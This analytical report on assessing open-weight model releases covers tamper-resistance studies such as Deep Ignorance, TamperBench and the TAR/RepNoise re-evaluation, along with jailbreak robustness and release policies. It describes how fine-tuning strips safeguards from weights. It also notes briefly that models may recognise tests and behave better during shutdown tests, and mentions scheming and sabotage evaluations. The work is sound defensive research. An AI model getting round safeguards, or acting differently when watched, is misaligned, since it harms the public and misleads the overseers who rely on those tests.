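| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Concordia tested five areas of risk | Published 104 days after release | Inputs and outputs only |

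None of these cases clearly combines early testing with full access. CAISI had the weights, but they were already public. The best arrangement would give a few trusted outsiders the weights before release, with enough time and computing power to run their own tampering tests. Tse and colleagues call for such full-access audits, and consider worst-case capability tests necessary before an open-weight release. Lending the weights to an auditor creates some risk of theft. That risk is a poor reason to refuse when the developer plans to publish the same weights in a few weeks, although a theft would matter if the tests led the developer to cancel the release.

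The assessor should also read the caveats that outside testers attach to their findings. CAISI measured how well GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreak prompts, then noted that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust. A developer that quoted the jailbreak result without this caveat would mislead its readers.

### Telling a serious test from a token one

Most of the necessary evidence should be in the model card or technical report. The table gives the signs to look for.

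| Question | Serious test | Token test |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did the developer test? | The bare weights and a tampered version, both identified exactly | The hosted product, or an unnamed version |
| How hard did the testers try? | The report gives the budget, tools and number of attempts | One attempt with default settings |
| Why did the model fail? | Refusals and wrong answers appear separately | A refusal counts as a lack of ability |
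| What did they compare it with? | The best open and closed models of the time, and human experts | Weak or outdated models |
| Who checked the work? | Named outsiders, with their access and terms | A partner's name and no details |
| What went wrong? | Failed methods, unwelcome results and limits | Only good news |

Elicitation effort is the hardest of these to judge. A developer that wants a low danger score can get one by not trying very hard, and the published score will look the same as one from a thorough test. Evidence that further effort had stopped helping is a useful sign that the developer tried hard enough. OpenAI tried several other ways to improve its altered model's hacking scores, and none added more than four percentage points.

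The number of attempts matters for a similar reason. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. An attacker working offline, perhaps searching published code for flaws, might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network would risk discovery long before then. A report that gives only the success rate for one attempt may therefore be reasonable for judging the risk from live attacks but greatly understate the risk from offline ones.

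Tse and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may exploit loopholes in the test. A model might therefore score low because it behaves better during a shutdown test than it would in real work. Developers should say whether they looked for signs of this, particularly when they report that an unwanted behaviour never occurred.

The choice of comparison models can make almost any release look harmless or alarming. DeepSeek R1 was a sensible comparison for gpt-oss in August 2025, but readers would learn very little from comparing it with a model released now. Given the lag AISI measured on hacking tests, a current comparison should include closed models from the previous 4 to 7 months as well as the best open ones. The developer should give each model similar tools and a similar number of attempts. Where it can't, it should explain which model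 benefits from the difference, as Wallace and colleagues did.

A developer doesn't have to publish everything. Detailed instructions for a tampering test could help an attacker, and OpenAI withheld its detailed methods and the altered weights. The assessor can accept this if outside reviewers saw the withheld material and could comment on it freely. Withholding the scores is much harder to justify. Dombrowski and colleagues note that Meta reported testing Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but gave neither methods nor results. Readers can't tell from such a report whether the company tested thoroughly or did very little.

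The amount of testing should also depend on how capable the model is. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive tests and an outside audit for a model that exceeds the best closed ones, and simpler tests for one that is well behind them. A small team that publishes a crop-disease model shouldn't be rated lower for not spending a million dollars on testing whether it could be made dangerous. The team could reasonably run a few standard capability tests, report the scores and explain why it stopped there.

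## Checking whether safeguards inside the weights last

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that someone can undo the safeguards in any open-weight model with enough fine-tuning on enough data. But some safeguards take far more work to remove than others. A safeguard that can be removed in an afternoon will stop hardly anyone who wants it gone, while one that takes a specialist team and hard-to-find data to remove could stop most people who might try. An assessor therefore needs to know which safeguards a developer built into the weights and how much effort each has withstood.

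### Three kinds of protection

Refusal training comes near the end of a model's development, after it has learned most of what it will know. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with suitable refusals and rewards it for declining similar requests. This changes how the model answers but leaves its knowledge largely intact, so an attacker doesn't have to teach it anything.

Refusal training has held up poorly against tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, with 40 attempts for each pairing of model and method. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully harmful). In its worst case, each model scored above 0.74 while keeping at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. This includes the Llama models, which had substantial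 safety training.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the weights hard to change in harmful ways. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the weights slightly so that the model does better on a batch of examples. Some defences simulate hostile fine-tuning during training and adjust the model until the simulated attacks achieve less. Others, known as unlearning, scramble the model's internal representation of a hazardous subject. Two recent proposals try to block the weight adjustments. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) finds the parts of a model that respond when it is trained on a forbidden subject, then changes them so that further training barely affects them. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) adds a layer that is meant to stop forbidden inputs from changing the weights in earlier layers. All these methods require the developer to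 anticipate what an attacker will do, and a single approach that the developer missed is enough for an attack to succeed.

Filtering the training data should last longer because an attacker has to teach the model the subject, which takes good data as well as computing power. The need for data may also explain why filtering works better for scientific subjects than for general tendencies such as toxicity, since only a few documents explain how to grow a particular virus, while a model can learn rudeness from text of almost any kind.

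### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The best-known test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the study by AISI, EleutherAI and Oxford that found the tenfold advantage over defences added afterwards. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filtering was meant to keep models from learning information relevant to biological weapons, and the researchers measured this knowledge with harmless questions on related topics.

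The filter first flagged documents that contained at least two suspicious terms from a keyword list, then used a small classifier to select which of them to remove. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training.

The team then fine-tuned the models on biology text of the kind it had filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier defences had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text didn't bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading defence that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material.

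Filtering did not measurably reduce unrelated abilities, including general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But O'Brien and colleagues warn that their filters removed many harmless documents, which could have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think good data is the bigger obstacle. The biology text came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and test questions. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

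Filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied at run time. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract. Filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so a filtered model with a search tool could use information it finds. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

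O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model. This is less reassuring for today's agents than for the small models in the experiment. Today's agents can collect dozens of papers and work out how they fit together, whereas the small models had no training in following instructions and took mostly multiple-choice tests on a single subject.

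### Newer results and removable modules

Two studies from 2026 support the case for filtering, though both used smaller models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases in them.

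Removing individual tokens worked much better than removing whole documents. On medical text, the largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, but not noticeably worse in more distant subjects. It also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, which answers the worry that a model must understand a hazard to refuse requests about it.

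The fine-tuning results are a reason not to quote the tenfold figure too freely. The largest token-filtered model needed 13 times as much data to recover its medical ability as a model treated with unlearning. With whole-document filtering, the method O'Brien and colleagues used, the advantage was only 1.5 times. The studies used different subjects, model sizes and rival defences, so they don't flatly contradict each other, but the advantage clearly depends on how the developer filters.

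Results from small models may not carry over to the largest ones. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering suppressed medical ability more strongly in larger models, but those models also needed less fine-tuning data, relative to their original training, to regain it. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

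A developer may also want to keep a dangerous skill for vetted customers while leaving it out of the public release. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train a model with a small add-on module for each sensitive subject. Training on virology papers always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the rest of the model, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. Deleting the module leaves a model close to one that was never trained on the papers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an earlier, similar method.

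The approach closely matched data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and did better when the labels were incomplete. In one experiment where the team labelled only half of the training data, the filtered models did as well on the sensitive subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, while the modular model did only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through. This may help explain why OpenAI's partial filtering of gpt-oss's biology data had no substantial effect. An assessor should ask how much hazardous material was left, as well as how much the developer removed.

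Roland and colleagues tested resistance to fine-tuning on only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the ability, and they don't know whether later stages, such as refusal training, would blur the separation between modules. A developer that uses this method has to delete the module from the published files, since a downloader could turn a disabled one back on.

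### How a developer's own test can mislead

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a defence called TAR and described it as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks its creators considered. They tested it against 28 attacks, some as long as 5,000 steps. A model protected by a second defence, RepNoise, reportedly still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

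Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google re-examined both in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which first appeared in December 2024. They took the published models and largely repeated the original tests. For RepNoise, they changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them differently in each of five runs. In two of the settings they tried, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as one without the defence, so an attacker could have beaten it by reshuffling the examples and trying a few more times.

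TAR had a measurement problem as well. The first version scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%, which showed that it still had the knowledge. A later version fixed this fault but became too cautious about harmless biology.

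Both defences were also supposed to remove harmful information. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on material that contained none of it, much of the harmful ability returned. A developer that says its model has "unlearned" a subject should therefore show that unrelated training doesn't bring the knowledge back.

Twenty of the 28 attacks on TAR used the same basic approach on the same dataset with different settings, so the testing was narrower than it appears. TAR's creators reported the average result in their main table, although they knew that two of the attacks had succeeded. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two raise it to 65%. The average is (26 × 25 + 2 × 65) / 28, or about 28%, which makes the safeguard look successful. But an attacker can choose the attack that works, so the assessor should look for the worst result.

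Outside tests still find much less resistance to tampering than developers report. Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, say that developers of tampering defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers have confirmed several hundred at most. Five of the 21 models in *TamperBench* had added defences, one of them TAR, and all five failed. *TamperBench* concentrated on refusals, so it doesn't show whether filtering would have done better. The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* also comes from a team attacking its own models.

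### What a credible claim looks like

Ratings for burglar-resistant safes are more informative than the label "tamper-resistant" on a model card because they specify the kind of attack a safe can withstand. Qi and colleagues give the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know that a longer attack or a better tool might open it.

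Here is an invented example of a useful claim about a model: "An outside laboratory had the full weights, two months and $100,000 of computing power. It tried nine kinds of modification, 40 times each. The most successful attempt raised the model's score on hazardous biology from 26% to 41%, compared with 70% for the same model without the safeguard." The reader learns who tested the safeguard, which modifications they tried and how much effort it withstood. The 70% figure matters because a low score after tampering could mean that the model was never good at biology.

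Tests should cover more than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who host a model themselves may have easier ways to bypass its safeguards without changing the weights. The developer should also say which threats it did not test. A safeguard that survives only ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning is still useful if the developer states that limit.

The testers should be free to design their own attacks after studying how the defence works, because developers can soon train against a fixed list. They should also be independent, which can be hard to arrange in such a small field. Stephen Casper, for example, co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, *TamperBench* and the review of open problems, so agreement among the three is slightly weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams.

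Claims about durability also need a date. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an attacker can increasingly get an AI model to do the engineering an attack requires. This is argued rather than measured, but it is plausible because models now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. If it is right, safeguards that depend on the attacker's lack of skill will weaken faster than those that depend on scarce data.

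### Safety classifiers published with the weights

Some developers also publish a separate model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Mistral released a much smaller one in August 2026, described in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). All three are free to use and modify.

Classifiers such as Shieldstral let the host write its own rules in plain language, whereas older ones usually have a fixed list of forbidden categories. A host might ask Shieldstral whether a message promotes violence. Shieldstral returns a score between no and yes, and the host decides how high a score should block the message. This flexibility helps because a discussion of malware may be fine on a security research site but out of place in a children's app.

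Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters, handles text and images, and runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory, so a small company could afford to run it. In Mistral's own tests, it matches or beats open classifiers up to seven times its size.

Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI's larger open-weight classifier scored 46.3% on the company's test of applying several policies, while GPT-5, a much bigger model, scored 43.2%. The classifier is still far from reliable. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples do better on complex tasks. OpenAI's open-weight classifiers can also be too expensive and slow to check every message, according to TechInformed.

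A hostile user can leave these tools off. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* says that the company offers no hosted version, so even an honest host has to install the classifier itself. Still, Shieldstral gives some support to Mistral's argument that its customers can add their own controls. Mistral released it after the Future of Life Institute's evidence cutoff, so a new assessment should count it in Mistral's favour.

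Besides publishing a classifier, a developer should help hosts by recommending one for each model it releases, supplying a starting set of rules, and reporting how many harmful messages the classifier and rules together catch and how many harmless ones they block. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) is a good example of such rules, ready-made for services that teenagers use. A developer that recommends another company's classifier and tests it properly deserves the same credit as one that builds its own.

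### How much credit to give

An assessor can credit the developer's work under practice and count only what survives a determined attacker under exposure.

| Protection | Practice credit | Exposure credit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Some, if the model refuses harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones | Almost none |
| Tamper-resistant training | Some, and more if it survives ordinary fine-tuning | Little, unless outsiders have tried hard to break it |
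| Data filtering | A lot, if the developer documents it and tests the result | Moderate, and only for the subjects filtered |
| Removable module | The same as filtering, if the published files leave it out | The same as filtering, if it survives equally hard tests |
| Companion classifier | Some, and more with rules and test results for the released model | None |

The assessor should base exposure credit on the measured result, whatever the method. If outsiders showed that a new kind of tamper-resistant training lasted longer than filtering, that training should get the higher mark. Protections can also work together, as filtering and circuit breaking did in *Deep Ignorance*, so the assessor should score the tested combination instead of adding up marks for each part.

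It is hard to give developers credit for filtering because they document it so poorly. A developer has good reason to keep the removed documents private, as O'Brien and colleagues did, because an attacker could easily train a model on them. But it can still publish which subjects it removed, what share of the data that was, and test scores from before and after fine-tuning. If a developer doesn't publish at least this information, an assessor should give filtering no exposure credit.

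## Checking how the decision to release was made

A developer can test a model thoroughly and then ignore the results because a rival is about to launch. A careless decision to release the weights can also turn out well by luck. An assessor should therefore judge how the developer made the decision as well as how the release turned out.

### Signs of a sound decision

| Feature | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
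|---|---|---|
| A threshold set in advance | A dated policy, older than the test results, that states which results would stop a release | A promise to release responsibly |
| A named body that can refuse | Its members, its voting rules and a release that it delayed or changed | A committee that only advises |
| Separate approval for hosting and for download | Two decisions, each based on tests of the right version | One launch decision for both |
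| A written reason | The risks, benefits, comparison models and remaining doubts, published with the model | A statement that the model passed its safety tests |

A threshold is a test result or level of risk at which the developer has to act. Developers need to set it before testing because people can easily explain away an alarming result once they have announced a launch date. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) also proposes that developers describe in advance the attackers that worry them, much as medical researchers fix their analysis plan before a trial. The description would cover an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without it, a developer could test against a lone novice and later present the result as covering a well-funded team.

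A release committee's power to refuse is its hardest feature to verify, because its meetings are private. A committee that has never delayed a release may have reviewed only safe models, or it may have no real power. An assessor should ask who appoints the members, whether the chief executive can overrule them, and whether they gain financially from a launch.

Developers need to approve hosting a model and releasing its weights for download separately, because a hosted model may be acceptable only because of filters and account bans that don't apply to downloaded weights. The written reason for releasing the weights should be specific enough for an outsider to disagree with a particular step. For a model that is good at hacking, for instance, the developer should explain why it expects defenders to benefit more than attackers.

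### Marginal risk and the dispute over it

Many developers justify a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and tools. If a model only repeats what anyone can find with a search engine, publishing it adds little danger, however alarming its answers look. This principle is fair because an assessor who ignored it would blame developers for harm that was already easy to do, and would discourage useful releases without improving safety.

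The dispute is mostly about what to compare the model with. Zhang notes that the comparison requires a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. Tse and colleagues add that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

An invented example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose that, with safeguards removed, a new open-weight model completes 55% of a set of hazardous tasks and the best existing open-weight model completes 40%. The best closed model could complete 70%, but its refusals, filters and account bans limit misusers to 5%.

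| Baseline | Score | Apparent increase from the release |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model without its safeguards | 70% | None |
| Closed model as the public can use it | 5% | 50 points |
| Best existing open-weight model without its safeguards | 40% | 15 points |

The last row gives the marginal risk, because 40% is the most that a misuser could achieve before the release. A developer that compared its model only with the closed model's full ability could claim that publishing adds no risk. That comparison helps judge how capable a model is, but misusers can't access the closed model's full ability.

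A model that scores the same as the best open model may still pose more risk. It may be cheaper to run, work in more languages or fit on a laptop, so more people could misuse it.

Even when people agree on a baseline, they can disagree about how large an increase is acceptable. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk, while Zhang summarises the same study as finding that the release could add new biological capabilities. The two statements are compatible because Zhang's summary doesn't specify the size of the increase. A threshold set in advance would have settled whether the increase was acceptable.

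### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 is an unusually detailed attempt to set such thresholds for open weights. The company published a 12-page summary on its website that evening. The document was gone by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relied on copies social media users had saved. The article gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be revising the text, but assessors shouldn't count it as a commitment in force until the company restores or confirms it. They should also keep dated copies of every policy they score.

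The policy sorts each model into one of three tiers by comparing it with other developers' models. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account.

| Tier | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard evaluation |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, mitigations, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
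| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

A red line is a level of risk that the developer treats as unacceptable. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. The test without service-side controls applies in every tier.

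DeepSeek sets a model's tier separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This prevents a mediocre overall score from hiding one dangerous skill. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open models on Epoch AI's hacking index but trailed the closed ones, so DeepSeek's rules would have put it in L2 for cyberattacks, whatever its tier in the other three areas.

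If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced measures to reduce the cyberattack capabilities of their advanced models. When a developer removes or reduces a capability, an assessor should ask for tampering tests to see whether it comes back.

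On paper, the policy does well on separate approval and written reasons. In each model card, DeepSeek will confirm that it evaluated the model under the policy, list the risk areas covered, summarise the results and give its reasons for release. Internally, it will record how severe and likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is, and how much risk the release adds, both by itself and together with earlier releases.

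The committee is harder to judge. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that it has at least seven members, drawn from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek will keep the teams that evaluate safety independent of those that manage releases. This helps, but some of the people who approve a release will still be people who built the model or will sell it. Outside members with a vote would be a stronger check than experts who are only invited. 刘 (2026) writes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that nobody yet knows whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

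Outsiders can't check whether DeepSeek follows its L3 rule, because the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. Showing such a margin for a leading model would also be difficult. Zhang quotes the machine learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In February 2026, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If DeepSeek claims a margin for a model at least as capable as Opus 4.6, it should publish at least a summary of the evidence and let an outside reviewer see the rest.

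### When small steps add up

Thresholds that depend on other models can move. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a test of dangerous capability, and every developer's rule allows a new release to exceed the best open model by at most three points. Five releases follow, each scoring two points higher than the last. The final column shows what would happen under a fixed limit of 67.

| Release | Score | Increase over the previous best | Rule of three points | Fixed limit of 67 |
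|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 62 | 2 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Second | 64 | 2 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Third | 66 | 2 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fourth | 68 | 2 | Allowed | Stopped |
| Fifth | 70 | 2 | Allowed | Stopped |

Each developer can truthfully call its own step small, yet the total rise is ten points. If one company had gone from 60 to 70 in a single release, the three-point rule would have stopped that release, although the public would have ended up with the same capability.

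Some points may also matter more than others. The step from 66 to 68 might let a novice complete a task that previously needed an expert. Tse and colleagues warn about this cumulative risk and recommend that developers periodically review whether the overall trend justifies a different threshold.

DeepSeek's policy guards against part of this problem. All five models would be L2 or L3, so each would need a red-line analysis, which doesn't depend on the previous best model. The weak point is L1, where one developer's reckless release can relax the rule for others. Suppose a rival publishes a model that scores 75, well past the red line, and DeepSeek's next model scores 74. DeepSeek's model is weaker than the strongest open model, so it counts as L1 and needs only a standard evaluation.

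The weaker model may be cheaper or easier to adapt than the stronger one the public already has. It would also add to the number of dangerous models in circulation, so removing the stronger one from the main download sites would achieve less. Some people would still accept its release, on the grounds that stopping it would protect hardly anyone. DeepSeek could close the gap by requiring a red-line analysis for any model above a fixed score, whatever its tier.

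An absolute limit would stop the gradual rise and hold even when rivals behave badly. It would also tell developers early in training which abilities could prevent a release. But it has considerable drawbacks. Nobody knows exactly which score corresponds to an unacceptable risk, and a developer close to the limit has a reason to test less thoroughly. If only one company observes the limit, its users lose a useful model while attackers download a competitor's. A fixed limit can also become too strict as defences improve.

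A developer should probably use comparison with other models to decide how much scrutiny a release needs, and an absolute limit to decide when to stop. It should review the limit on a regular schedule, publish its reasons for any change, and avoid raising the limit just after a new model exceeds it.

Even if developers don't track cumulative risk, an assessor can do so by choosing one reference model, such as the best open-weight model at the start of the year, and reporting how far each later release exceeds it. In the example, the fifth release would be ten points above the reference, not two.

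### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

The joint framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 takes a less mechanical approach. Tse and colleagues set thresholds by judging four dimensions together:

| Dimension | What it covers | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where and under what oversight people use the model | Becomes much more varied and harder to track |
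| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Includes everyone who can download the model |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without added safeguards | Includes whatever a well-resourced attacker could draw out by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from harm | May improve, because defenders get the model too |

The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. The same capability may therefore be acceptable in a hosted model but too dangerous in a downloadable one. The downloadable model may also become acceptable later, for example once most organisations can fix security flaws within days.

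The framework gives a sensible account of what matters but little for an assessor to check. It has no scale for any of its dimensions and no formula for combining them, so two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Resilience also varies greatly between countries, while released weights become available in all of them at once. A developer that relies on good defences should say whose defences it means and consider the hospitals and small companies that are slowest to install updates.

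The framework is more concrete about attackers, whom it divides into four tiers. Ordinary users leave the weights unchanged and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain it fully and build it into an agent. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to the original developer's.

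These tiers help an assessor check whether a developer's written reason is realistic. Ordinary users can download a version of a model that a professional team has altered, so it is not enough for a developer to argue that the model is too large for those users to modify. The developer has to consider what the most capable likely attacker could make, and then who could use it.

The final judgement puts each model in one of three zones. The developer can openly release the weights of a green-zone model because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have altered to cause harm. A yellow-zone model needs extra safeguards and a restricted or staged release, perhaps with access only for approved researchers. For a red-zone model, the developer suspends or postpones the release. The requirement to consider altered versions is the most valuable part of this scheme,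 because it keeps a model out of the green zone if it is safe only while its refusals remain in place.

The framework leaves loss of control out of the risks it identifies, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. The exclusion fits poorly with the set of red lines the framework adopts, which includes loss of control.

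Leaving out loss of control is also hard to reconcile with Concordia's own shutdown tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro that month. The tests suggest that removing a host's protections can make one relevant behaviour more common, though they don't show that a downloaded copy would escape anyone's control. Tse and colleagues say they will add loss of control if evidence shows that open release amplifies it. Until then, an assessor using the framework should add it, as DeepSeek's policy does.

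### Releasing in stages

A staged release opens access in steps, such as first to vetted testers, then through a hosted service and finally as a download. The developer can learn from the earlier steps while it still controls the weights. Staging lowers the risk of the final release only if something changes before then, such as defenders fixing vulnerable software or the developer strengthening the model.

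Z.ai followed this pattern with GLM-5.3, releasing it to vetted security partners first and publishing the weights last. Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But their source is a statement Z.ai posted on 14 August, before the weights came out in September. The statement is evidence of what Z.ai planned, but not that it finished the evaluations or what it would have done about a bad result.

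Z.ai still deserves credit for giving up some speed in a competitive market. To earn full credit, it would need to publish the partners' findings and the conditions for moving from one stage to the next. An assessor should also check that the planned date was the earliest possible date, so that a serious finding could have extended the delay.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, describes a similar approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company asks whether the model is safe, considering which harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is and what happens if someone removes its safeguards. The company also asks whether defences in the wider ecosystem are ready, such as whether organisations can fix their systems early or catch an attack in progress. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It might start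 with monitored access through its own service, then let customers fine-tune the model there before anyone can download it.

On the second question, Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges a conflict. Defenders need to work with capable models to prepare for them, but widening access also lets in more people who might misuse them. If access widens slowly, what defenders learn from an old model may be of little use against a newer one. Giving vetted defenders access first is a reasonable compromise, provided that small organisations also receive the resulting fixes.

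Thinking Machines Lab relied mainly on marginal risk when it decided to release its Inkling models. Because Inkling was not among the most capable models, the company mainly asked whether its weights would add a material risk beyond existing open models. It recognised that matching those models wasn't sufficient, so it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful skills easier to use.

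The evidence came from internal tests, a fine-tuning study of worst-case capabilities, and four outside organisations with early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users. FAR.AI tested dangerous knowledge and hacking, while Apollo Research looked for loss-of-control behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

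This is one of the better-documented release decisions, and the breadth of outside testing beforehand is especially good. However, the company published its two-part test on 31 July, after the models were out. An assessor can't treat it as a threshold set in advance for Inkling, but can hold the company to it from the next release onwards. The decision also relied on comparison with existing open models, so the objection to the five small steps applies here too. A later, stronger model will be a harder test of the question about readiness.

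### The minimum that the law requires

Some developers have legal duties before release, though these mostly concern testing and documents:

| Rule | Open-weight models covered | Main duties before or at release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary general-purpose models | Models on the EU market, with an exemption for open-source releases | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training content | Law |
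| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations, with no open-source exemption | Evaluation, adversarial testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity and full documentation | Law |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Systemic-risk models from developers that sign it | A safety framework with measurable risk tiers | Voluntary way to comply |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A transparency report, plus a safety framework and risk summaries from large developers | Law |
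| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | The open-source ecosystem in general | Warnings about risks and a statement of prohibited uses | Recommendations |

The AI Act's exemption for open models is narrow. Under Article 53, it frees a developer from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, so a licence that bars commercial use would not qualify. The developer must also publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models.

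The Act uses computing power as a rough sign of such risk, which can miss capable models. A common way to estimate training operations is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. A model that used 40 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 40 billion × 30 trillion = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the EU's threshold and about one-fourteenth of California's, even if the model were very good at hacking. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such risk, but an assessor shouldn't assume that a model is harmless because it triggers no legal duties.

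The Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a threshold set in advance. The European Union (2025) says that developers can rely on the Code's safety chapter to meet the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models. Signatories define measurable risk levels and decide which they will accept. Their safeguards also have to withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, given how the developer distributes the model. An open-weight developer that signs the chapter can't meet this requirement with refusal training that a downloader can easily remove.

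SB 53 has no open-source exemption, and it counts letting other people copy or modify a model as deploying it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk and how they use the results when deciding whether to deploy. They must also summarise those assessments when they release a new model. The law doesn't set a level of risk above which they have to withhold a model. Zhang observes that governments have mostly required transparency in this area and seldom prescribed particular technical measures.

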